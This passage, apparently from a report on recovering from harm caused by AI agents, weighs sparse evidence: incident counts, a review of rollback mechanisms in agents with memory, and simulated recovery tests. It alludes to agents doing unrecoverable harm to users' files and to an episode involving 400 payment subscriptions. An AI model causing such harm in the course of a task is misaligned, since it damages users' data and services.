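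Four incidents are too few to give a rate of successful recovery, and the 40% figure for unrecoverable harm in the 290 reports covers only files on users' own machines. Research on agents adds little. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that retain information between sessions. Only 27 included any way to roll back decisions affected by that information, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it took. They searched specifically for work on rollback, so a poor search is unlikely to explain the low count, though they don't claim to have found everything. The count doesn't show how many companies keep ordinary database backups.

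Xu's later study tested recovery in a dedicated set of tests. All 138 applicable recoveries succeeded, taking a median of 0.28 seconds on Linux and 1.09 seconds on Windows. These were single actions on a simulated service, so the times don't show how long a company would need to reinstate 400 subscriptions at a real payment provider.
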